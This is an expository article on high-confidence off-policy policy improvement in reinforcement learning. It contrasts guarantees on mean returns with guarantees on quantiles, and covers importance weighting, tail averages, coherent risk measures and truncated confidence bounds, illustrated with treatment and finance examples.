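# Mean and quantile guarantees in high-confidence off-policy policy improvement

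## Policies, return distributions and the two probabilities in a guarantee

High-confidence policy improvement is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The methods use records of decisions made under one rule to look for a better rule, and propose it only if a statistical test supports it at a confidence level the user has chosen. The test usually concerns the average outcome under the new rule. Some researchers test a low quantile of the outcomes instead, because a rule can raise the average while making the worst outcomes worse. The two tests lead to different guarantees and need different data.

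### Episodes, policies and returns

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) uses the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease as its motivating example. Doctors already have a way of treating the disease, and the hospital keeps records. One patient's course of treatment is an episode. At each step, the doctor observes the patient's state (symptoms, test results) and chooses an action, such as a drug or a dose. The patient's condition then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance. A number called the reward measures how good the new condition is. This repeats until the treatment ends.

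A policy is the rule for picking actions. It may involve chance, so π(a|s) stands for the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. The return of an episode, written G, is its total reward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms find good policies by trying actions and observing the results, which is harmless in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that in clinical trials, online education and customer management, the environment includes the patients, students and customers, and that nobody has an accurate simulator of their biology or psychology. The algorithm knows little early in learning, so its mistakes can harm real people. In healthcare,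 researchers can rarely evaluate a learned policy by running it live because of the risk to patients, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2025).

Off-policy evaluation uses episodes generated by an old policy, the behaviour policy β, to estimate how a new policy, the evaluation policy π, would perform. When the result is a confidence bound rather than a single estimate, the method is called high-confidence off-policy evaluation, or HCOPE. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) regard such bounds as crucial where health or money is at stake.

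### The return as a random variable

Two patients under the same policy can have very different returns. G is therefore a random variable, and its cumulative distribution function F gives, for every value g, the probability of a return of at most g:

F(g) = Pr(G ≤ g)

Suppose a policy returns 0 in 4 episodes out of 100, 40 in 6, 60 in 40 and 80 in 50. With return on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, the graph of F is a staircase that rises to 0.04 at a return of 0, to 0.10 at 40, to 0.50 at 60 and to 1 at 80. F⁻¹(u) is the return at which a horizontal line drawn rightward from height u on the vertical axis first meets the staircase. The mean, the quantile and the tail average can all be computed from F⁻¹.

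The mean μ is the average of F⁻¹(u) over all heights u from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 40 + 0.40 × 60 + 0.50 × 80 = 66.4.

The α-quantile is the smallest return g for which F(g) is at least α. For α = 0.05 it is 40, since F(0) is only 0.04. In finance, the α-quantile is called the value at risk.

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average of F⁻¹(u) over the heights from 0 to α:

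CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

The worst 5% of episodes are the 4% that return 0 and another 1% that return 40, so the tail average is (0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 40)/0.05 = 8.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the equivalent integral for costs, where the bad tail is the upper one, and note that it handles discrete outcomes and ties. A simpler formula adds up every return at or below the quantile, weighted by its probability, and divides by α. This can give the wrong answer when returns are discrete. On the staircase above it gives 2.4/0.05 = 48, which is higher than the quantile of 40, because it counts all six percentage points at 40 when only one of them belongs to the worst 5%. Chandak and colleagues write their sample estimator in the simpler form. It agrees with the integral when returns vary continuously, but an analyst whose returns take only a few values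 should use the integral.

### Reweighting another policy's episodes

The records show how returns are distributed under β, but the analyst wants to know how they would be distributed under π. The standard correction weights each recorded episode by its probability under π divided by its probability under β.

Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step the doctor either treats or waits. The behaviour policy treats with probability 0.5 at each step, and the evaluation policy treats with probability 0.8. Treating therefore has a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and waiting has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weight of an episode is the product of its two ratios.

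| Actions | Return | Probability under β | Probability under π | Weight ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat, treat | 10 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 |
| treat, wait | 6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
| wait, treat | 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 |
| wait, wait | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The average return under β is 5. Multiplying each return by its weight before averaging gives 0.25 × (25.6 + 3.84 + 2.56 + 0) = 8, which is exactly the mean under π. The weights also correct probabilities. Half of β's episodes return 4 or less, but the weighted share is 0.25 × (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.20, which is the probability under π. With a finite set of records, the weighted average only approximates the true value, but it is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many data sets.

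For an episode of T steps the importance weight is

ρ = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)

The probability of a whole episode also depends on how the patient's body responds to each drug, which nobody knows exactly. Thomas proves that these factors cancel when the analyst divides one episode probability by the other, because they are the same under both policies. The analyst therefore needs no model of the disease, only the probabilities with which the two policies choose actions. Those probabilities can be hard to obtain for β, which Chandak and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. A recommendation system can log its own action probabilities as it runs, but for doctors an analyst has to estimate them from the records.

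All of this requires β to have had some chance of taking every action that π may take (β(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0), a condition called overlap. If the behaviour policy in the example had never treated at the second step, the records would contain no episodes to reweight for the first and third rows of the table, which make up 80% of what π would do. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) describes the same problem for deterministic strategies that prescribe either keeping or discharging a patient at each decision point. Overlap fails when a strategy prescribes an action for patients in a condition in which clinicians never took it, and estimates for any patient who passes through that condition become unreliable.

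Chandak and colleagues make the somewhat stronger assumption that β gives every action π may take a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. This keeps the weights finite, but a product of many ratios can still be very large. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly notes that importance sampling is unbiased when support is strong but can have extreme variance.

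### What δ measures and what α measures

From the weighted records the analyst computes a number b and issues a certificate. It may take either of two forms:

- With confidence 95%, the mean is at least b.
- With confidence 95%, at most 5% of episodes return less than b.

Both contain the error rate δ = 0.05, which is one minus the confidence. Only the quantile certificate contains a tail level, α = 0.05. Writing them out shows where each probability sits:

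Pr over data sets { μ ≥ b } ≥ 1 − δ

Pr over data sets { Pr over episodes (G < b) ≤ α } ≥ 1 − δ

The quantile certificate has one probability inside another. The inner probability is about what happens to patients once the policy is running, and the outer one is about whether the records are misleading. An analyst can issue the certificate by showing, with 95% confidence, that the 5%-quantile of the return is at least b. The mean and quantile certificates will generally have different values of b, even when the same records support both.

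To see what δ means, suppose 1,000 hospitals have the same kind of patients and the same behaviour policy. Each collects its own records and runs the same calculation for the same new policy. The true mean and the true F are the same at every hospital, but b varies because it depends on which patients happened to turn up. With δ = 0.05, at most about 50 of the hospitals should end up with a false certificate, and no hospital can tell from its own records whether it is one of them.

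The 95% in a 95% confidence lower bound describes how often the method produces a correct bound over repeated data sets. Thomas warns that it is commonly misread as a probability about a single computed bound. If the method gives a lower bound of 0.8 on a new policy's performance, it would be wrong to report that the performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. Once the data have been collected, no randomness remains, and the performance either is at least 0.8 or it is not.

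The tail level α, by contrast, limits the fraction of episodes that return less than b under the new policy. If a hospital has a correct quantile certificate with α = 0.05 and treats 1,000 patients under the new policy, around 50 of them may still have returns below b. The certificate also doesn't limit how far below b those returns fall. The staircase policy above satisfies "at most 5% of episodes return less than 40", but 4% of its episodes return 0.

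García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction between inherent uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the system, and parameter uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the system exactly. Roughly, α corresponds to inherent uncertainty and δ to parameter uncertainty. More records reduce only parameter uncertainty, so a hospital that wants fewer badly treated patients needs a different policy.

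Before anyone collects data, the two numbers together bound the chance that a future patient's return will fall below whatever b the analyst certifies. With probability at least 0.95, the certificate is true and the chance of a return below b is at most 0.05. Otherwise, the certificate is false and that chance could be anything up to 1. The total chance is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, or nearly 10%, although both settings in the certificate were 5%.

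The mean certificate has no inner probability over episodes, and lowering δ does not add one. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within their budget of 25, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 100. If cost is treated as negative return, this policy satisfies the certificate "the mean return is at least −25". Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes it less likely that an unlucky data set has produced a false bound on the mean, but one episode in ten still costs four times the budget. Even an analyst who knew that the mean return was exactly −10 could not tell from it whether every episode costs 10 or one in ten costs 100.

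In practice, a smaller δ (a higher confidence level) lowers b when the records stay the same, and keeping b unchanged takes more data.

### The 2015 definition of a safe algorithm

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the mean certificate into a requirement on a whole algorithm. The user chooses a baseline μ₀, for instance the expected return of the policy now in use, and an error rate δ. The algorithm takes in the records and either returns a new policy or reports that it found no solution. It is safe if

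Pr over data sets { the algorithm returns a policy with μ < μ₀ } ≤ δ

Returning no solution never counts as an error, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Thomas shows this with a deliberately useless algorithm that returns nothing with probability 1 − δ and some policy otherwise. If the user has set the baseline above what any policy can achieve, every policy the algorithm returns is bad, yet the algorithm is still safe by the definition. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee means that, with confidence 95%, the algorithm will either return nothing or return a policy that clears the baseline. It does not mean that a policy the algorithm has returned clears the baseline with confidence 95%. An algorithm is useful only if it also returns good policies often, which the definition does not require.

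The probability δ also leaves out the chance that the world changes. Thomas and colleagues assume that future patients will arrive and respond as those in the records did. In his dissertation, Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after the hospital has collected its data. The calculation will then be too optimistic about that drug, whatever the value of δ.

Under this definition, which does not involve α, a returned policy counts as good if its expected return reaches the baseline, however much the returns of individual episodes vary.

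## What the mean hides and what a quantile hides

An analyst with unlimited records still has to choose which property of a policy to certify. Suppose a hospital gives each course of treatment a return from 0, the worst possible result, to 1, the best, and knows the exact return distributions of three policies. The error rate δ then plays no part in comparing them.

- Under policy A, returns spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8.
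- Policy B returns 0.9 in 92 episodes out of 100 and 0 in the other eight.
- Policy C returns 0.9 in 96 episodes out of 100 and 0 in the other four.

| Policy | Mean | 5%-quantile | Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.828 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.864 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

If the hospital now uses A and sets its baseline at 0.70, B's mean return easily clears the baseline. The hospital would therefore approve the switch under a mean certificate, although A never returns less than 0.6 and B returns 0 for about 80 patients in every 1,000. García and Fernández reproduce an older example by Heger in which the mean is an even worse guide. Apart from a discounted reward that both policies collect, one policy has a mean return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the other returns 310 every time. Choosing the policy with the higher mean raises the average return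 by 1 and lowers the worst case by 266.

The 5%-quantile ranks B below A and C above A, although C's failures are as bad as B's. B and C differ only in how often they fail: B fails in 8% of episodes and C in 4%, just under the tail level. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori describe portfolios whose returns have the same shape in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. Someone who sells protection against a rare event earns a little almost every time and occasionally loses a great deal. If the event's probability is below 5%, the 5% value at risk shows no risk.

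An algorithm that maximises the 5%-quantile therefore gains nothing by removing C's failures. It would even choose C over a policy that returns 0.89 every time, because C's 5%-quantile is 0.9, although C fails in 4% of episodes and returns only 0.01 more in the rest. The steady policy has the higher mean, 0.89 to 0.864, because even rare failures lower the mean.

Requiring both certificates would not solve the problem, because C beats A on both the mean and the quantile. The tail average is better for A than for C, and Chandak and colleagues bound it from off-policy records too. Ranking policies only by their worst possible return would also put A ahead of C, but it would tie B and C even though B fails twice as often. García and Fernández report that a learning method based on this worst-case criterion was extremely pessimistic when Gaskett tested it in a simulated world with cliffs.

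### When losses can be pooled

The mean is a good target for anyone who bears the total of many episodes. Take an insurer that covers 1,000 patients under policy B, and suppose that their treatments succeed or fail independently. The standard deviation of one return is 0.9 × √(0.92 × 0.08), or about 0.244. The average of 1,000 returns has a standard deviation of 0.244/√1000, or about 0.0077. Its distribution is close to a normal curve, so its 5%-quantile is about

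0.828 − 1.645 × 0.0077 ≈ 0.815

Under policy A, the average cannot exceed 0.8 even if every patient does as well as possible. The insurer should therefore prefer B even if it cares only about its own bad years. This holds even for a pool of ten patients, where the 5%-quantile of the average is 0.72 under B and about 0.67 under A.

This argument holds only if failures are independent. Suppose instead that B fails when a drug batch is contaminated, and that all 1,000 patients receive the same batch, which is contaminated with probability 0.08. The average then has the same distribution as a single return, so its 5%-quantile is 0. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and an analyst can't tell from the distribution of single-episode returns how strongly failures cluster.

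Pooling also assumes that good results in some episodes can make up for bad results in others. That is true of an advertiser's revenue or an insurer's payments, but much less clear for patients, because one patient's recovery does not compensate another for a bad outcome.

### Writing risk aversion into the reward

A different defence of the mean comes from expected-utility theory. In this theory, a person whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the mean of some utility function u(G). If the person dislikes risk, u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. A hospital could replace each episode's return with its utility, for example by giving zero reward until the last step and u(G) at the end. It could then certify the mean of u(G) with the methods it would use for the mean return.

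The utility has to apply to an episode's total reward. Applying a concave function to each step's reward and summing the results penalises uneven rewards within an episode, which is different from penalising uneven returns between patients.

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, list expected exponential utility among the main risk-sensitive criteria for sequential decisions. One version, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1, is

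u(g) = (1 − e^(−kg)) / (1 − e^(−k))

where a larger k means a stronger aversion to risk. The three policies have these mean utilities:

| k | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| 4 | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.951 |

With k = 2, B is better than A. With k = 3, A is better than B but C is still the best of the three, and with k = 4 the hospital should choose A. Someone therefore has to choose k. One way is to ask which certain return would be as good as a coin toss between returns of 0 and 1. An answer of 0.28 corresponds to k = 2, 0.21 to k = 3 and 0.17 to k = 4. A clinician would probably struggle to justify answering 0.21 rather than 0.17, yet the choice between C and A depends on that difference.

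Recent work on treatment policies has not removed this difficulty. Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, build a utility by subtracting a penalty for side effects from the benefit of each stage of treatment. The analyst has to choose how much each side effect counts, how large the penalty can become and how sharply it rises. Raising only the curvature parameter, which controls how sharply the penalty rises, from 1 to 3 cuts the penalty for a patient halfway up the side-effect scale from 38% of the maximum to 18%. Lei and Qu fix these values before learning begins and then check how much the results change under other values. The penalty does not settle how to treat differences between patients, and for that they maximise a quantile of the total utility.

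Choosing by a quantile also involves a value judgement. A hospital that prefers C to a steady 0.89 because of the 5%-quantile has implicitly decided how much a disaster matters. With an explicit utility, the hospital can at least try a range of values. B is worse than C at every k in the table because the two policies have the same possible outcomes and B fails more often, so the only disagreement is about A and C.

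### One patient, one episode

The pooling argument is of little help to someone who goes through one episode. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis, argues that in planning, when performance depends on a one-off return, the law of large numbers does not apply, so the expected return is no longer an appropriate objective.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Expected-utility theory applies to a single gamble as well as to a thousand, so a patient who will be treated only once might reasonably accept an 8% chance of failure for a better result otherwise. But this patient can't count on good and bad results averaging out, so the mean return is the right criterion only if the patient is indifferent to risk on the scale the hospital uses to measure returns.

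In a hospital, each episode is a different patient. Policy B has a high average because it gives about 920 patients in 1,000 a better result than A could, while about 80 receive nothing. A quantile certificate limits the share of patients who are badly treated but does not identify them. Policy C's failures might occur at random, or they might all occur in the same 4% of patients, such as those with a particular kidney disease. The pooled return distribution would be the same in both cases, and so would the certificate.

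Quantile certificates also suit decisions in which people can name a harmful level more easily than they can quantify the harm. *Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles* (Linn, Laber and Stefanski, 2014) gives the examples of remission from depression and of bringing an obese patient's weight below a target set for that patient. A doctor can state such a target without deciding how much weight loss would be as good as a remission.

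For a fixed threshold b, this approach can be written as a constraint on expected utility. If each episode scores 1 when its return is at least b and 0 otherwise, the mean score is the probability of reaching b, so "at most 5% of episodes return less than b" is the same as "the mean score is at least 0.95". This score is a step utility function, so a return just below b counts the same as a catastrophic one, and exceeding b earns no extra credit.

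Linn and colleagues found that choosing an algorithm based on the equivalence can be a mistake. Q-learning works backwards from the last decision, estimating how good each action would be. They showed that, for a large class of simple models, applying Q-learning for binary outcomes to these scores produces the same treatment rule whatever the threshold, even though the best rule changes drastically with the threshold.

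Thresholds are not always available, either. For sepsis, Lei and Qu cite low blood pressure and persistently high lactate as recognised danger signs, but in their applications they had no established clinical limit on the total burden of harm during treatment. They therefore set the limit at 85% of the average burden in the records, which ties it to past practice without establishing what is safe.

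### Low quantiles for safety, medians for noisy data

Statisticians have studied quantile targets for some time for treatment regimes, which are policies that choose treatments based on patients' characteristics. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) notes that most of that field has looked for the regime with the best average outcome. *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) shows what changes when the target is a quantile.

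In the simulated example, patients differ in one characteristic, X, which lies between 0 and 1. Treatment changes the mean outcome by 3 − 5X, so it helps on average when X is below 0.6. It also makes outcomes more variable, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 + 2X.

| Who receives treatment | Mean outcome | 25%-quantile | 10%-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| X up to 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
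| X up to 0.5 | 2.37 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| X up to 0.6 | 2.40 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| Everybody | 2.00 | −0.02 | −2.29 |

The regime with the best mean treats everyone up to X = 0.6, but its 10%-quantile is lower than if nobody were treated. The reason is clearest at the cut-off, where treatment has no effect on the mean but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.2. Moving the cut-off to 0.5 lowers the mean by only 0.03 and raises the 10%-quantile to 0.20. Moving it to 0.2 gives the best 10%-quantile in the table but lowers the mean to 2.00. An analyst would probably want to see the whole table before choosing.

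Wang and colleagues suggest interpreting the lower tail as the weaker patients. In their model, though, chance affects who ends up there more than X does, so a regime chosen for its performance at a low quantile protects unlucky patients as well as weaker ones.

Finding such a regime is harder than finding the one with the best mean, because the quantile for a population is not the average of the quantiles for individual patients. Linn and colleagues prove that the analyst can search in two stages. For each value q, the analyst first finds the regime with the highest probability of an outcome above q, and then raises q until that probability drops below 1 − α. The last q before the drop is the best α-quantile any regime can achieve, up to an arbitrarily small error. *Successive classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes* (2025) starts from the same description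 of a quantile, for a single choice between two treatments. These methods look for the best regime but lack the option of returning no solution, which a safe algorithm in the 2015 sense must have.

Chandak and colleagues recommend value at risk or the tail average for safety-critical uses such as automated healthcare, and the median for online recommendations, where the data are noisy. A low quantile reflects bad episodes, while the median is useful because extreme episodes, including those a safety engineer would worry about, barely affect it. Policies B and C both have a median of 0.9, and B's would stay at 0.9 even if B failed in 49 out of 100 episodes.

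*Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Liu and Kennedy, 2021) uses a job-training programme to explain why an analyst might prefer the median to the mean. Among people without a college degree, the programme raises income by about 22 for 20% of participants and lowers it by about 5 for the other 80%. Without the programme, the typical change is 0. The mean change with it is 0.2 × 22 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.4, so a regime that maximises the mean enrols everyone in the group. The median change with it is about −4.7, so a regime based on the group's median enrols nobody.

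This robustness becomes a drawback when the signs are reversed. If 20% of participants lost 22 and 80% gained 5, the mean would be −0.4 and the median about 4.7. The median-based regime would enrol the whole group, and one participant in five would suffer a large loss.

Liu and Kennedy mainly object to taking the median over the whole population at once. Suppose half the population has degrees and their incomes rise by about 9 whether or not they enrol in the programme. If people without degrees stay out, the population median is about 4.5. If they enrol, it rises to about 8.2. The 20% of them who gain move from below the median to above it, while the 80% who lose were already below it, so their losses hardly affect it. A regime that maximises the population median therefore enrols people without degrees.

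Suppose instead that the graduates' incomes change by about −4, again regardless of the programme. Enrolling the others would now lower the population median, so the same criterion keeps them out, even though the programme's effect on them hasn't changed. Liu and Kennedy call this a form of unfairness and say that it also arises with other quantiles. It also arises with a quantile certificate on the return, which pools all episodes. They propose taking the median within each group of similar people and then averaging over the groups. That prevents one group's results from changing another's treatment, but each median still doesn't reflect how bad the group's worst outcomes are.

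The two kinds of quantile differ in how much data they need. With n episodes recorded under the policy itself, the variance of an estimated α-quantile is roughly

α(1 − α) / (n f²)

where f is the density of returns at the quantile, in other words how thickly returns cluster around it. For normally distributed returns, estimating the median as precisely as the mean takes about 1.6 times as many episodes, and the 5%-quantile about 4.5 times as many, because few returns fall near it. When a few returns are enormous, the mean becomes hard to estimate and the median does not. Liu and Kennedy's best achievable variances show the same contrast. The one for the mean contains the variance of outcomes, and the one for the median contains only the density at the median. Acerbi and colleagues warn that value at risk has a large statistical error, especially at very small tail levels. "Quantiles are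 robust" is thus good advice about the median and poor advice about the tail.

### Diversification and coherence

A quantile can also discourage diversification. Suppose a drug company can put its whole budget into one project whose return has the same distribution as policy C's, or put half into each of two such projects that succeed or fail independently. With one project, the return is 0.9 with probability 0.96 and otherwise 0. With two, the possible results are:

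- both succeed and the company gets 0.9, with probability 0.9216;
- one succeeds and the company gets 0.45, with probability 0.0768;
- both fail and the company gets 0, with probability 0.0016.

Splitting the budget cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16% and leaves the mean unchanged. But the 5%-quantile drops from 0.9 to 0.45, because the probability of at least one failure is above 5%. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes, however, rises from 0.18 to about 0.44.

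Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Write R(X) for the risk of an uncertain return X, with larger values meaning more risk. The properties are as follows:

- If X is never worse than Y, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- Adding a certain amount c to the return lowers the risk by c.
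- Doubling the stake doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Combining two positions creates no extra risk: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

As a measure of risk, minus the quantile satisfies the first three properties but can violate the last, subadditivity, as it does for the two projects. Minus the tail average, known in finance as expected shortfall, satisfies all four.

Acerbi and colleagues prove subadditivity for the tail average. The worst 5% of cases for the total X + Y need not be the worst 5% for X alone, so X's average over those cases is at least as high as X's own tail average. The same is true of Y. Adding the two inequalities shows that the tail average of the total is at least the sum of the separate tail averages. This argument doesn't apply to a quantile, because a quantile is a single point on the cumulative distribution and averages nothing.

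Their numerical example uses two bonds that never default together. Each pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2% and 100 otherwise. An investor who buys two units of the same bond gets a 5%-quantile of 180 and a tail average of 156. Buying one unit of each bond makes both figures 170. An optimiser that maximises only the quantile would choose the concentrated portfolio, even though it can pay as little as 140 and the mixed one never pays less than 170.

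Finance has largely accepted the case against the quantile. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), this argument lay behind the Basel Committee's decision to replace value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its rules for market risk. *Expected Shortfall* presents the tail average as the natural alternative to value at risk, and denies that value at risk is a measure of risk at all. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, gives a more precise reason for choosing expected shortfall. It is the smallest coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of returns and is never less than value at risk.

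*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) defends the quantile, arguing that diversification is not always beneficial and that a subadditive measure gives banks a reason to merge until they are too big to fail. It also points out that a standard textbook counterexample to the subadditivity of value at risk disappears at levels above 98%, and cites a proof that value at risk is subadditive far enough into the tail if asset returns follow a power law in that region.

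The drug company's problem disappears at a stricter tail level. At α = 0.03, the quantile is 0 for one project and 0.45 for two, so splitting the budget looks better. But the result about power laws gives little reassurance about policies like C, because returns between 0 and 1 have no power-law tail, and the problem occurs whenever the probability of outright failure is just below the tail level.

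How much coherence matters for a treatment policy depends on who bears the returns. If every episode happens to a different patient, nobody bears the sum X + Y, so a violation of subadditivity is no objection to a limit on the share of badly treated patients. If one insurer bears the returns of thousands of independent episodes, it needs almost no information beyond the mean. Coherence matters most between these cases, when one party bears the returns of a few large episodes or of many that tend to fail together.

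## Bounding the mean return from another policy's data

To issue a mean certificate, an analyst has to calculate the lower bound b from the records. The analyst usually turns each recorded episode into an estimate of μ, then works out how far the average of those estimates could plausibly lie above μ.

### The weighted return

The estimate from a single episode is its weighted return, ρG. In the treat-or-wait example, ρG averaged exactly 8, the mean under π. A short calculation shows that the two always agree when overlap holds. Let P_β(h) and P_π(h) be the probabilities of a complete episode h under the two policies. The weight of the episode is P_π(h)/P_β(h), so

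E_β[ρG] = Σ P_β(h) × [P_π(h)/P_β(h)] × G(h) = Σ P_π(h) G(h) = μ

The sums run over every episode β can produce. Overlap guarantees that these include every episode π can produce, so the last sum equals μ. Replacing G with 1 in the same calculation shows that the weights have mean 1.

Without overlap, some of π's episodes are missing from the last sum. If no return is negative, the sum is then at most μ, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on μ. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves this and rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out negative values. The bound can be too low to be useful. If the doctor in the treat-or-wait example had never treated at the second step, the weighted returns would average 0.96 instead of 8.

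### Why long episodes produce extreme weights

Being unbiased says nothing about how much the estimate varies, and over many steps the weights vary enormously. Suppose β chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while π chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5, and under β the two are equally likely. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is

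(1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25

The steps are independent here, so the second moment of the whole weight (the average of ρ²) is 1.25 multiplied by itself T times.

| Steps T | Second moment of ρ | Median ρ | Largest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 0.24 | 58 |
| 20 | 87 | 0.056 | 3,325 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 0.0000006 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The variance of ρ is its second moment minus 1. Estimating even the average weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 8,600 episodes if each has 20 steps, and about 490 billion if each has 100.

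The median weight shrinks as episodes get longer, although the mean stays at 1, because a few rare episodes account for most of the total weight. With 100 steps, more than half of that total belongs to episodes in which β took π's preferred action at least 75 times, which happens about once in 3.5 million episodes. An analyst with 100,000 records has less than a 3% chance of seeing one of these episodes, so the estimate will almost always be far too low. Very occasionally it will be far too high, and these overestimates make it unbiased.

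Thomas found the same pattern in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The behaviour policy picked one of four directions at random. The new policy had a mean return of 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weighted returns from 500,000 random episodes also averaged 0.900. But about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3. A weighted return could have reached about 9 × 10⁵⁹, because an episode could last 100 steps and each step could multiply the weight by almost 4.

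The weights vary much less when the policies mostly agree, because a step at which they choose actions with the same probabilities multiplies the weight by 1. If the two policies in the table differed at only ten of the 100 steps, the second moment would be 9.3 instead of 4.9 billion.

### The truncated empirical Bernstein bound

Many confidence bounds for an average depend on the largest value a single observation could take. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the best known, applies to n independent observations between 0 and M. It subtracts

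M × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

from their average. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, also uses the sample variance, and the part of its margin that depends on M shrinks like M/n instead of M/√n. Neither is much help when M is astronomically large.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh dealt with this by cutting large values down. Choose a cutoff c and replace each weighted return X = ρG by Y = min(X, c). Let Ȳ be the average of the n truncated values and s² their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, μ is at least

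b = Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Truncation keeps the bound valid because Y is never larger than X. The mean of Y is therefore at most μ, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on μ. Since X is never negative, Y lies between 0 and c, and the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with c in place of M. The argument gives only lower bounds, because an upper bound on the mean of Y need not be an upper bound on μ.

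A higher cutoff c removes less of the mean but makes the last term of the formula larger. With 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, that term is about 0.009 for c = 100 and about 0.86 for c = 10,000, which is nearly the whole range of possible means.

The inequality requires a cutoff c fixed independently of the records used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the records to choose it. For each candidate c, they calculate the mean and variance of the truncated values in this set and use them to predict the bound that the remaining records would give. They pick the c with the highest predicted bound and apply the formula to the remaining records. They also require c to be at least 1, since μ cannot exceed 1. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside a fifth of the records instead.

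An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues, which Thomas describes, used the fifth-largest weight in the data as its cutoff and set every weight at or above it to zero. It computed the cutoff and the bound from the same data, so its error rate was only approximately δ. In Thomas's gridworld experiments, it still gave lower, less useful bounds than the exact truncated method.

Thomas and colleagues' test on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, shows how much truncation helps. They had 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, the largest they observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

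| Method | 95% lower bound on μ |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein without truncation | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The two negative bounds are useless because the mean is already known to be at least 0. Anderson's method (1969) bounds the whole distribution of the weighted returns and derives a bound on their mean from it. This bound depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, but the method requires all the records to come from one behaviour policy. The truncated bound also works with records from several policies, if the analyst weights each episode using the policy that produced it. Its best cutoff in this test was about 100.

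### The t-test and the bootstrap

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues set two standard statistical methods beside the truncated bound. One is Student's t-test. With X̄ the average of the untruncated weighted returns and s their standard deviation, its lower bound is

b = X̄ − t × s/√n

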